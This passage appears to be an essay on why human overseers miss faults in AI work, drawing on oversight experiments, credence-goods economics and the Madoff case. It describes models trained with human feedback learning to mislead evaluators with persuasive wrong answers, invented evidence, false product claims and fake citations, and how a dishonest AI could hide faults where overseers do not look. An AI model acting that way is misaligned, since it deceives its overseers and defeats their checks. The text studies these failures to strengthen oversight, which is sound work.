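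These results do not show that web searches are generally useless, because the authors wrote the questions to defeat web searches. The results also do not isolate the concept gap. Many questions need several steps of scientific reasoning, so a non-specialist might find the right concept and still apply it badly. On the other hand, people knew what was at issue, as they did with the exam questions in Bowman's experiment.

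AI systems have since overtaken the specialists. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. By the end of 2025, the best models were scoring above 90%. A non-specialist checking such a model's answers with a search engine would now be right far less often than the model, and so might be tempted to defer to it.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI's answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they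 knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a last estimate.

One group received only the AI's answer. The other also received six questions, written by the same AI, to guide their research into that answer. This guidance made no reliable difference to accuracy, as the group with it was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who copied all of them would have done at least as well as either group and saved about 16 hours of research.

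After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

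Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the searcher would probably have found and recognised one. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and research into a wrong answer exposes the error with probability d. If research never casts doubt on a right answer, then the chance that the AI is right after a search finds nothing is:

P(right) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

A specialist who would catch half the errors (d = 0.5) can reasonably go from 75% to 86% confidence after finding no contradiction. Someone who would catch one error in twenty should move only to 76%, however long they read. On wrong answers, a searcher who weighed the evidence properly would lose confidence on average, because some searches would expose the error. The participants gained confidence on these answers, which suggests that they overrated their ability to recognise a contradiction.

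An earlier experiment by the same team tested a different aid, AI-written arguments for both possible answers. All 192 participants could talk freely with an older model, and half of them also saw the arguments. Those who saw them scored 73%, the rest scored 69%, and the model alone scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple aids and to questions with two possible answers. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they say the confirmation bias might not appear with stronger methods or expert judges. Their null results are therefore weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work. They are, however, a reason to compare any proposed method with simply accepting the AI's answer. Many earlier experiments made that baseline easy to beat by assigning the AI the wrong side half the time.

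### Asking the AI what to ask

If the overseer doesn't know the right question to ask, the AI may be able to suggest it. The research guidance was an attempt to do this, but it failed. For each of the 12 questions that the AI answered wrongly, specialists reviewed the six research questions it had suggested. In every case, at least one seemed likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. On average, only 39% did, rising to 55% among those the AI had marked as high priority. Participants often had a useful question in front of them, but they had to pick it out from several less useful ones and then answer it in an unfamiliar subject within 20 minutes.

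Longer conversations don't obviously help either. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman's sandwiching experiment, they found that participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants didn't talk to the model at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That approach could score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person caught none of the model's errors in unfamiliar subjects.

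An overseer also depends on how the AI responds to a badly chosen question. Someone who asks "Is the difference between the two death rates too large to be luck?" is assuming that the comparison is fair. Van der Meij notes that a cooperative person who knows such an assumption is false will correct it instead of answering the question. An AI could truthfully report the chi-squared result and leave the accountant more confident than before. The overseer needs the AI to volunteer things they did not ask about, as well as to answer truthfully.

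The AI's choice of words may also steer the overseer. In Brennan's experiments, people typed questions to what they believed was a computer, which sometimes answered with a different word from theirs, such as "school" for "college". People switched to the computer's word at the next opportunity 37% of the time, even though their own had worked. With a spoken interface, the figure was 58%. Those synonyms were harmless, but an overseer who searches with the phrase "untreated patients" from the drug summary has also accepted the grouping that caused the error.

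Suggested questions have an advantage over suggested answers because the overseer can investigate them without taking the AI's word. A dishonest AI gains little from suggesting a bad question beyond wasting the overseer's time, so it has more reason to leave out a good one. For the drug trial, it could propose checking whether the groups were of similar age, whether any patient appeared twice and whether the sample was large enough. A careful human reviewer might ask the same questions, and only someone who already had the concept would notice that nobody had asked about starting dates. An honest AI that had missed its own mistake could produce the same list. Another AI with a reason to find fault might supply the missing question, or the overseer might think of it if taught the concept beforehand. But an overseer who relies on the AI under review has to assume that the AI knows about the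 fault and will mention it.

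## How faults come to sit where the overseer cannot look

Suppose a fault can sit in any of three parts of an AI system's report: the arithmetic, the choice of sources, or the way the report divides people into groups. The overseer catches 60% of the faults in the arithmetic and 30% of those in the sources. She catches none in the grouping, because she has no idea that it can go wrong. If a fault is equally likely to be in each part, she has a 30% chance of catching it. If someone who knows her habits chooses where to put the fault, they can put it in the grouping, and she will miss it. Suppose more time and better tools then raise her first two rates to 90%. Her chance of catching a randomly placed fault doubles to 60%, but she still misses every fault in the grouping.

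| | Arithmetic | Sources | Grouping | Fault placed at random | Fault placed deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| After | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

In a test with randomly placed faults, she would now catch twice as many, but she is no more likely than before to catch a deliberately hidden one. Her chance of catching a random fault is the average of the three rates. If the fault is hidden by someone who knows those rates, her chance is the lowest of the three, so only raising the lowest rate helps.

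Faults can gather where the overseer cannot look through selection, even if no one hides them. If a developer keeps correcting the faults that overseers notice, the ones they don't notice remain. Concealment differs in that a person or system chooses a place because the overseer won't look there. Economists have measured concealment in everyday markets, where experiments are easier to run than in investment fraud. Research on AI training has mostly measured selection.

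### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge whether it was necessary, or how good it was, even after receiving it. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether she needed it. By contrast, someone buying clothes can inspect them first, and someone buying wine finds out how good it is by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists repairs, medical treatment, software and taxi rides in an unknown city as examples of credence goods.

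Sellers can cheat in three ways, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, illustrate with a leaking cooler in a car:

- **Undertreatment:** the mechanic replaces a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the leak comes back.
- **Overtreatment:** the mechanic fits a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough.
- **Overcharging:** the mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a cooler.

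The driver eventually discovers undertreatment because the leak returns. But after overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs perfectly, so a driver who judges the repair by how the car runs has no reason to complain.

Two rules protect buyers. Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment. Verifiability lets the buyer see what the seller did, which prevents overcharging. A mechanic might hand over the old part, for example, but the buyer can't tell from the part whether it needed replacing. Similarly, an overseer can use an AI system's activity log to see which checks the system ran, but not whether they were the right ones. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability made trade much more efficient and verifiability had little effect.

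Liability works only if somebody can eventually establish that the service failed, which is often hard in medicine, as Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Liability also doesn't prevent the other kinds of cheating. When *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) put language models in the role of sellers under a liability rule, the models always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a preference for equal outcomes.

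### Taxi rides in Athens

Taxi rides suit research on cheating because a driver can hardly mistake which trip a passenger needs, and a satellite tracker shows where the car went. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues had undercover passengers take 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. In groups of three, they took the same trip in separate taxis at almost the same time. One acted as a local and just named the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but mentioned that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, suggesting that he also didn't know the taxi fares, which are the same throughout Greece.

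Drivers took foreigners and Greek visitors on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals, and the foreigners' detours were no longer than the Greek visitors'. However, drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners and only 6% of the Greek speakers, so a Greek who admitted to not knowing the streets got a longer ride but usually paid the correct fare for it.

The passengers were experimenters with hidden trackers, so their real ability to detect cheating didn't depend on the role they played. The roles changed only what drivers believed about them, and the drivers' cheating changed with those beliefs. It fits the results less well to suppose that foreigners might find it harder to complain to the authorities, or that drivers might expect never to see them again. The 2011 working paper of the same study argues that both explanations predict foreigners would also get longer detours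 than Greek visitors, which they didn't.

The working paper, based on 174 rides, also reports that drivers invented surcharges in 12 of the 19 cases of overcharging and applied the night rate during the day in six. A passenger who has never heard of a night rate won't check whether the meter is set to it, which is close to a concept gap. The comparison isn't exact, since any tourist knows that a taxi driver can overcharge. Drivers also seem to have preferred cheating they could explain away. About 45% of rides included a detour of at least 5%, which a driver can blame on traffic, while only 11% involved overcharging, which has no such excuse.

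The sums were small. On average, detours added about 5% to the distance and less than one euro to the fare. When drivers overcharged, they added about three euros, or 25%. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, 77% of whom paid the correct fare for the route they took. A blind spot therefore gives sellers an opportunity to cheat, but how often they take it also depends on their motives.

### Arriving with the wrong diagnosis

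After the taxi study, Balafoutas advised buyers to avoid seeming clueless, for example by memorising a few technical terms before visiting a mechanic. A later experiment suggests this can backfire.

For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter bought 12 identical laptops and loosened the memory modules in each. The laptops beeped and wouldn't start, but a repairer only had to push the modules back into place. According to a website, the beeps could mean a problem with the memory or with the main board, which would cost much more to fix. The researchers emailed different versions of the customer's request to computer shops in five German cities. The people who delivered the laptops didn't know which version each shop had received.

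| What the email said | Average price of the repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38.21 |
| Probably the memory (correct) | €44.85 |
| Probably the main board (wrong) | €84.50 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47.09 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €86.86 |

The average price rose slightly with the correct diagnosis, but that could easily be chance. It more than doubled with the wrong diagnosis, though excluding one €450 bill brings that average down to €67.10. Each version went to only about 24 shops, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Extra work probably doesn't explain the higher prices. In the researchers' later survey of 30 shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said that a wrong guess would add little or no time.

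A customer who blames the main board tells the shop which expensive explanation she is ready to believe. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a theoretical model with the same result, in which sellers most often cheat customers who have reason to fear a serious problem, because those customers are more willing to accept an expensive recommendation. Customers couldn't tell from the website which of the two causes was the real one, so those who repeated what they had read took a risk and gained nothing even if they were right.

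An overseer who tells an AI system "I suspect the sample was too small" reveals which fault she has in mind. An honest system could use the hint to explain what is wrong, but a system hiding a different fault would learn that it can satisfy her by discussing the sample size.

### When silence stops being a bad sign

Sellers often volunteer information even when no law requires it. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers can learn as much from a seller's silence as from an admission. Suppose five people are each selling a used laptop, and the batteries last two, four, six, eight and ten hours. Each seller can prove the battery life at no cost, and buyers pay according to the battery life they expect.

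1. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, six hours. The sellers with eight and ten hours gain by proving it.
2. Buyers now expect four hours from the silent sellers, the average of two, four and six. The seller with six hours speaks up.
3. The average of the last two is three hours, so the seller with four hours speaks up as well.
4. Only the worst laptop is left, and buyers can infer its battery life from the seller's silence.

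The argument assumes that buyers know batteries differ and notice when a seller doesn't mention them. Suppose instead that several firms sell analyses of drug trials to the accountant from the first section, who has never thought about when to start counting patients. The accountant trusts a report equally whether or not it says when the count started, so a firm that started at the right time gains nothing by saying so, and one that started at the wrong time loses nothing by staying silent. In the laptop market, disclosure begins because the seller with the best battery is paid less than the laptop is worth. Here the good firm isn't underpaid, so disclosure never begins. A trial statistician reading the same reports would be suspicious of any that left out the starting dates.

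General caution doesn't restart the process. If the accountant suspects that all such reports have unknown flaws and trusts each of them 20% less, good and bad firms suffer equally, and neither has a reason to mention starting dates. Competition sometimes does. A good firm could explain immortal time bias to the accountant to win customers from a careless rival. But that firm would pay for the lesson while every other good firm also benefited, and the accountant might become more suspicious of drug trials in general. If an AI system is the only one reporting on its own work, it has no rival with a reason to teach the overseer what to check.

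### Faults that nobody hides

The repair experiment also tested whether online ratings help people who can't judge a repair. Better-rated shops charged less for the same job, even though reviewers wrote mostly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Honest pricing apparently tended to accompany qualities that customers could see. But among the reviews that the ratings site Yelp had set aside as less reliable, better ratings went with higher prices. Ratings by people who can't see a quality may still indicate it, until someone tries to raise the ratings directly.

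AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a large scale. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Training makes the faults that raters notice rarer because they lower the score, but it doesn't penalize the faults that raters miss. This happens even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and has no information about what raters overlook.

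In the three-part report, this lowers the overseer's catch rate. Suppose the arithmetic, sources and grouping each start with 100 faults, she catches them at the original rates of 60%, 30% and 0%, and each round of training removes the faults she catches. After five rounds, about one fault remains in the arithmetic and 17 in the sources, but all 100 remain in the grouping. The work has improved, with the total down from 300 faults to about 118. But she caught 90 faults in the first round and would catch only about six in the next, so she could easily conclude that hardly any are left.

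Training could also replace faults that raters notice with faults they don't, so the total might not fall. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset Bowman and colleagues had also used, and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the story. In the second task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

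| Task and what training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: predicted human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their work more often in all three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

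In the programming task, Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as a stand-in for human approval, because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three. After training, the model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of, whereas its earlier ones had usually failed the first. The model also made fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for, and its code was harder to read. On the story questions, it learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, a kind of rhetorical influence that can also sway judges in debates between AI systems. None of this required the evaluators to lack a concept. They knew what tests were for and could have written better ones with more time, but they would be even less likely to catch a fault they had no concept of.

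### How far the early result holds

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found serious problems in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the story at all, so it could reward answers for being argued convincingly but not for being correct.

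They repeated the training on story questions with the chatbot-preference reward, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's scores no longer improved while its answers got worse. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two cases. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, still says it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws explained most of the effect in that task. It includes a reply from the original team, who defend the missing story as a realistic imitation of raters who don't have time to read long documents.

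The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, so Wen and colleagues' figures for the story questions shouldn't be taken as estimates of how much RLHF usually misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their repair also shows that training made the model more accurate when the ratings carried information about the truth, and more persuasive when they carried none. If raters lack a concept, their ratings carry no information about the truth where that concept is needed, even if they have every document they could ask for.

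Experiments since then have found similar patterns with other kinds of feedback. For *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using ratings from a simulated customer straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell, eventually below what customers would have got by buying nothing. One chatbot learned to say that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when none of them did. When the simulated customer rated the advice only after seeing how the purchase turned out, the real value of the advice rose, and a study with human participants also favoured this method.

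Delaying the rating works because a television is an experience good, and its owner will find out its resolution. Delay would help much less with a credence good. The accountant could wait a year after approving the drug analysis and still see nothing wrong, because patients who get worse on a useless drug look much like patients for whom a useful drug failed.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to freely downloadable models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the models' original versions to 56.7% after the training that turns them into assistants. A simple program that scored only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Raters who don't look sources up could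 have caused the increase by favouring such answers, but Naboulsi considers that unproven. The trained models may just have been following instructions to provide sources, and the increase wasn't concentrated on the questions where he had predicted it would be. Most raters could check a reference, so these faults survive because checking takes effort rather than because nobody has thought of it.

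Training against automated checks also selects for faults that the checks miss. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 program repairs that had passed the tests used as a reward during training. Of these, 87 were wrong, 97 were right, and the evidence was inconclusive for the rest. Additional tests caught only a quarter of the wrong repairs. Just over half of the wrong repairs were in tasks that had no additional tests, so better tests for other tasks could not have exposed them. Human raters can also reward errors that they share with the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which training on people's preferences produces a model that agrees with them too readily. An accountant who assumes that the two groups in a trial are comparable would probably give a high rating to an analysis based on the same assumption.

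### Why the cause matters for the defence

Concealment and selection can leave a fault in the same place, but a defence against one may fail against the other. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified bad behaviour in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, whose misleading answers had emerged from training. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the origin of the fault explains the result. Still, there is no obvious reason why a detector for deliberate sabotage would also pick up mistakes that raters happened to miss.

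Seeming knowledgeable protects only against concealment. The Athens drivers cheated less when they believed the passenger would notice, whether or not he would have. Faults left by selection are already in the model when the overseer checks its work, so bluffing can't remove them. Real knowledge helps against both, but differently. The faults left by selection are ones that raters missed during training, so an epidemiologist has a good chance of finding them if the raters lacked her expertise. But someone hiding a fault from her would take her expertise into account and look for a place she doesn't check.

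## Financial fraud against laypeople and inexperienced examiners

Fraudsters have a strong motive to find out what others don't check. Their targets range from people who have never studied finance to partners in large accounting firms. In a few cases, researchers or investigators have recorded what the targets knew and what they overlooked.

### A guaranteed 25% a year

In September 2025 the FINRA Foundation, which is attached to the body that regulates American brokerage firms, surveyed 1,004 adults and asked whether they would invest in an opportunity that promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return every year for the next 5 years". *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% would invest, 21% definitely and 42% probably. Investors did worse than non-investors, with 72% willing to invest compared with 52%.

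At that rate, $10,000 would become about $30,500 in five years. No honest seller can promise this, because investors demand higher returns for taking higher risks. If a 25% return really carried no risk, banks would borrow all they could at lower rates and buy the whole investment themselves, so the seller would have no reason to offer it to strangers. Respondents saw the full offer, so they weren't missing information, but those who would have invested may have lacked the idea that a return can't be both very high and perfectly safe.

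When asked how confident they were that they could identify a financial fraud before it cost them money, 71% of respondents and 75% of investors chose four or five on a five-point scale. Fontes and colleagues compared this confidence with the answers about the investment, but the confidence question covered every kind of financial fraud. Someone may be rightly confident of recognising a fake message from a bank yet know nothing about investments.

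One hypothetical question can't show how many people would hand over their money. Saying yes risked no money, and respondents couldn't look up the seller or ask a friend. Some may have accepted the guarantee as part of the puzzle, in which case investing is the sensible answer. The question also doesn't seem to measure vulnerability to fraud in general. People earning over $100,000 missed the signs more often than people earning under $50,000 (74% against 58%), but fewer of them had lost money to fraud in the past year (10% against 19%).

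Respondents also saw no honest investment for comparison, so their answers may reflect a general willingness to invest. Suppose investors would accept 90% of honest offers and 72% of fraudulent ones, while non-investors would accept 52% of each. The investors would fall for more frauds even though they were the only group able to distinguish fraudulent offers from honest ones.

The question did come before any mention of fraud, which is an important strength because respondents had to notice the problem unprompted, as a real customer would. Their answers are therefore reasonable evidence that many adults don't find a large risk-free return suspicious unless someone has already made them think about fraud.

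### Financial knowledge and the frauds people can name

Financial knowledge may still help people detect fraud despite the investors' poor showing, because people can own investments without knowing much about them. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2019), in *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, analysed a 2016 survey of 5,698 Americans who had answered nine questions on subjects such as long-term returns and spreading money across investments. About 26% of respondents had detected fraud, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on financial knowledge were three percentage points more likely to have done so.

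Engels and colleagues, however, count fraud as detected when a respondent reported that someone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission in the past five years. A person who was never targeted gives the same answer as a person who overlooked a theft, so the researchers had to assume that everyone was about equally likely to be a target. That assumption matters because people with more accounts may attract more thieves. The researchers adjusted for the number of financial products people used, but in the raw figures, 57% of people with all eight of the traditional products on their list reported fraud, compared with 15% of those with none.

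Spotting a strange card payment also takes less financial knowledge than rejecting a guaranteed 25% return. People only have to compare their statement with what they remember buying, whereas to reject the guaranteed return they need some idea of where returns come from. Engels and colleagues cite a study closer to the FINRA question, Andreou and Philip (2018), in which financially knowledgeable young people were more likely to turn down an invitation to join a fraudulent scheme.

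After accounting for financial knowledge, Engels and colleagues found that people who checked their statements and bills for errors were no more likely to report fraud than people who didn't. This would fit the drug example, in which the accountant's careful checking achieved nothing, but it is weak evidence because the study's measure of detection is doubtful.

*Patterns in Fraud Awareness* (Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring which faults people can name. In a 2023 survey by the research organisation RAND, 1,509 American adults listed up to five schemes or tactics that fraudsters use. The researchers sorted the answers into five kinds.

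| Kind of fraud | Example | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | A caller asks for your account details | 50% |
| Threat-based | A message warns that your computer has a virus | 20% |
| Opportunity-based | You must pay a fee to collect a prize | 17% |
| Consumer-based | A company sells a worthless car warranty | 16% |
| Imposter-based | A caller pretends to be from your bank | 14% |

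The percentages add up to 117%, so the average person named only about 1.2 of the five kinds of fraud, despite giving 3.4 answers. Many must have listed several versions of the same fraud or given answers too vague to classify. The guaranteed 25% return belongs to the opportunity-based kind, which five people in six didn't mention.

Respondents also took a three-question quiz on interest, inflation and diversification. People who answered more questions correctly were more likely to mention each kind of fraud except the opportunity-based kind, possibly because none of these subjects teaches people to be suspicious of good news. Someone can calculate compound interest correctly without questioning whether an investment will pay the promised return.

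Failing to think of a fraud is different from failing to recognise it, as Basaran Sahin and colleagues accept. The list therefore measures which frauds come to mind without help, which is what matters when nobody has told a person to be suspicious. It probably understates what people could recognise with a prompt. Naming a kind of fraud had no clear link with whether targeted people went on to deal with the fraudster. People who mentioned threats were less likely to have lost money, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether knowing about threats protected them.

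### What a list of red flags can teach

Fraud education often relies on red flags, which are surface signs that people can learn to spot without understanding the business. Someone who has never thought about risk and return can still learn to distrust the words "guaranteed" and "risk-free".

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 investment offers are fraudulent, and that 60 of the fraudulent offers and 99 of the honest ones promise a guaranteed return. Then 38% of the 159 offers with a guarantee are frauds, compared with 0.4% of the 9,841 without one. A person who rejects every offer with a guarantee avoids 60% of the frauds and gives up only 1% of the honest offers, without needing to know anything about finance.

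But fraudsters can read the list too. If they stop promising guarantees, all 100 frauds will be among the offers without guarantees, making up 1% of that group. The list then catches none of them and may even do harm, because anyone who still treats a missing guarantee as a good sign now underestimates the risk by more than half.

Randomised trials suggest that teaching people about fraud helps for a while. In Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), a few minutes of online text or video about investment fraud made people less willing to invest in fraudulent offers. The effect faded over the following months, although a reminder helped to preserve it. Surveys are less encouraging but harder to interpret. Fontes and colleagues found that people who kept up with information about fraud lost money about as often as people who didn't (15% against 12%), perhaps because many started reading about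 it only after a loss.

Reminders can help people remember a list of red flags, but they can't extend it to schemes its writers have never seen. Trials also can't show how people would handle a new scheme if the test offers contain the signs they were taught. Teaching the reason behind a red flag should help more. Someone taught only to "beware of guarantees" may miss the same offer from a seller who avoids the word, but knowing that high returns come with risk would still give them a reason to doubt it. This takes longer to teach because it includes some finance.

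### Sixteen years of warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff fooled the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, even though professional examiners know that fraud exists and can demand records. He ran a well-known share-trading firm and also managed clients' money. He told these clients that he bought shares in large companies and used options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. In fact, he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, and the trades on his clients' statements were fictitious.

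After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed the scheme. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. They published their findings in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), which runs to 477 pages. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators about six substantial complaints, some of which arrived in several versions:

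- In 1992, the SEC learned of an unregistered company offering "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. The company placed all the money with Madoff.
- In 2000, 2001 and 2005, the investment analyst Harry Markopolos sent versions of a detailed complaint. In the last, entitled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".
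- In 2003, a respected hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading as many options as he claimed. The manager also found that Madoff's returns had borne no relation to the stock market for more than ten years.
- In 2004, SEC examiners came across emails in which employees of another investment firm explained their doubts about Madoff.
- In October 2005, an anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million suspected "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale".
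- In 2006, a "concerned citizen" accused Madoff of mixing a client's money with funds that his firm controlled. The same person wrote again in 2008 to say that Madoff kept two sets of records.

The writer of one of the 2004 emails started from the fact that every option has someone on the other side of the contract. If Madoff had traded his options on an exchange, they would have been part of the exchange's total trading, but that total was too small. If he had traded privately, he would have needed partners for enormous contracts, and the writer thought it inconceivable that he could find any. Madoff therefore had to be misrepresenting his trading. The employees based their doubts on publicly available information.

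The SEC carried out three examinations and two enforcement investigations related to Madoff's investment business.

| Inquiry | What staff concentrated on | Outside evidence they failed to use |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | An associate who placed clients' money with Madoff | They got a depository's records of Madoff's shareholdings from Madoff, not from the depository |
| Washington examination, 2004 | Front-running | They drafted a request for trading data to NASD, a brokers' regulatory association, but never sent it |
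| New York examination, 2005 | Front-running and cherry-picking | A financial institution reported no activity in Madoff's account, and nobody followed this up |
| Enforcement investigation, 2006 | Whether Madoff should register as an adviser, and what his investors had disclosed | NASD reported no options positions on a chosen date, and staff took no further steps |

Front-running means trading for oneself just before a customer's large order moves the price. Cherry-picking means giving the profitable trades to one account and the losing ones to another. Both are illegal, but they require real trades.

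The experts Kotz hired thought the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme was to confirm the trades with an independent party, which the SEC never did. According to Kotz's account in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), his staff later did this by comparing clients' statements with the depository's records for particular dates, including the day Madoff testified to the SEC. They saw immediately that Madoff had traded nowhere near the amounts he claimed.

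### What the examiners did not understand

After two parties agree on a trade, other institutions match their records and transfer the shares and the money, steps known as clearing and settlement. A genuine trade therefore leaves evidence that the trader doesn't control. Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General found in *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) that the examiners of 2004 and 2005 didn't understand how Madoff's firm was supposed to be executing, clearing and settling its trades.

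The SEC's examiners also tended to look for the kinds of fraud they knew. Managers said that the Washington team concentrated on front-running because it was the group's area of expertise, although a separate tip had pointed in that direction. The hedge fund manager hadn't explicitly mentioned front-running. To check for it, the team had to ask whether Madoff traded before or after his customers, which assumed that he traded at all. The radiologists who missed a gorilla while searching for nodules had a similar problem, but their mistake did no harm, whereas the SEC's examiners missed a fraud that a complaint had described to them.

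Neither team consulted the SEC staff who specialised in investment advisers and would have known to verify Madoff's returns and find out who held his clients' assets. The New York examination started eight months late because managers were waiting for a particular examiner who supposedly understood options, and they didn't ask other offices for someone sooner. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes the inspector general's finding that some staff had little experience of share and options trading and a background in "general litigation".

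Yet the staff did have the concept of a Ponzi scheme. In 1992, they had suspected Madoff's associate of running one. They made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but apparently never considered that Madoff might be repaying them with money from his other clients. An SEC manager recognised signs of a Ponzi scheme in the 2003 complaint, and the examiners who found the 2004 emails thought they raised "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

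The examiners had also thought of the right check, since they drafted letters asking for outside records. But they seem not to have understood how little work it involved. The Washington examiners said it would take too long to review NASD's data. Kotz pointed out that they would have received very little, because Madoff wasn't making the trades he had reported to clients. Anyone who understood settlement would have known that records for a few days could show whether the trades had happened, and that an almost empty reply would be alarming. The New York examination did get a reply showing no activity, but the assistant director who received it saw no need to follow up.

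This comes close to a concept gap, but a narrow one. The staff didn't understand what an empty record meant, and they could have found out by asking a colleague. Even their mistaken theory of front-running could have led them to the truth, because the Washington team needed the same NASD data to test it.

### A correct warning that changed nothing

The SEC's Boston office understood Markopolos's 2005 complaint and wanted an investigation. It passed the case to New York, where Madoff was based. To make sure New York took it seriously, the head of the Boston office emailed his counterpart directly, and Boston checked a couple of weeks later that someone had taken it on.

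In New York, the enforcement staff discounted the complaint almost immediately. Markopolos wasn't an insider, and he had mentioned a reward, so they thought he was after money. According to Time, a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to him and declined to take his thick file on Madoff. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that a careful reading of the complaint would have weakened suspicion about his motives. In it, Markopolos called a Ponzi scheme a highly likely explanation for Madoff's returns and front-running an unlikely one. He could potentially have claimed a reward only for front-running, so if he had mainly wanted money, he would have argued for that instead.

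The New York staff judged Markopolos when they could have checked his claims. They didn't need to trust him about the volume of options trading, because other institutions held the figures. In terms of the product in the first section, he had raised their chance of being able to name the fault to almost 100%, but their chance of finding it stayed close to zero because nobody completed the check that would have revealed it.

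Several other causes contributed, and more knowledge of finance would have done little about some of them, most clearly the examiners' deference to Madoff. They caught him contradicting himself, but when they asked him to explain, they accepted implausible answers. He spent hours with junior staff, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. He became angry when they asked for certain documents, and their supervisors gave them little support. Kotz thought many people couldn't believe Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme.

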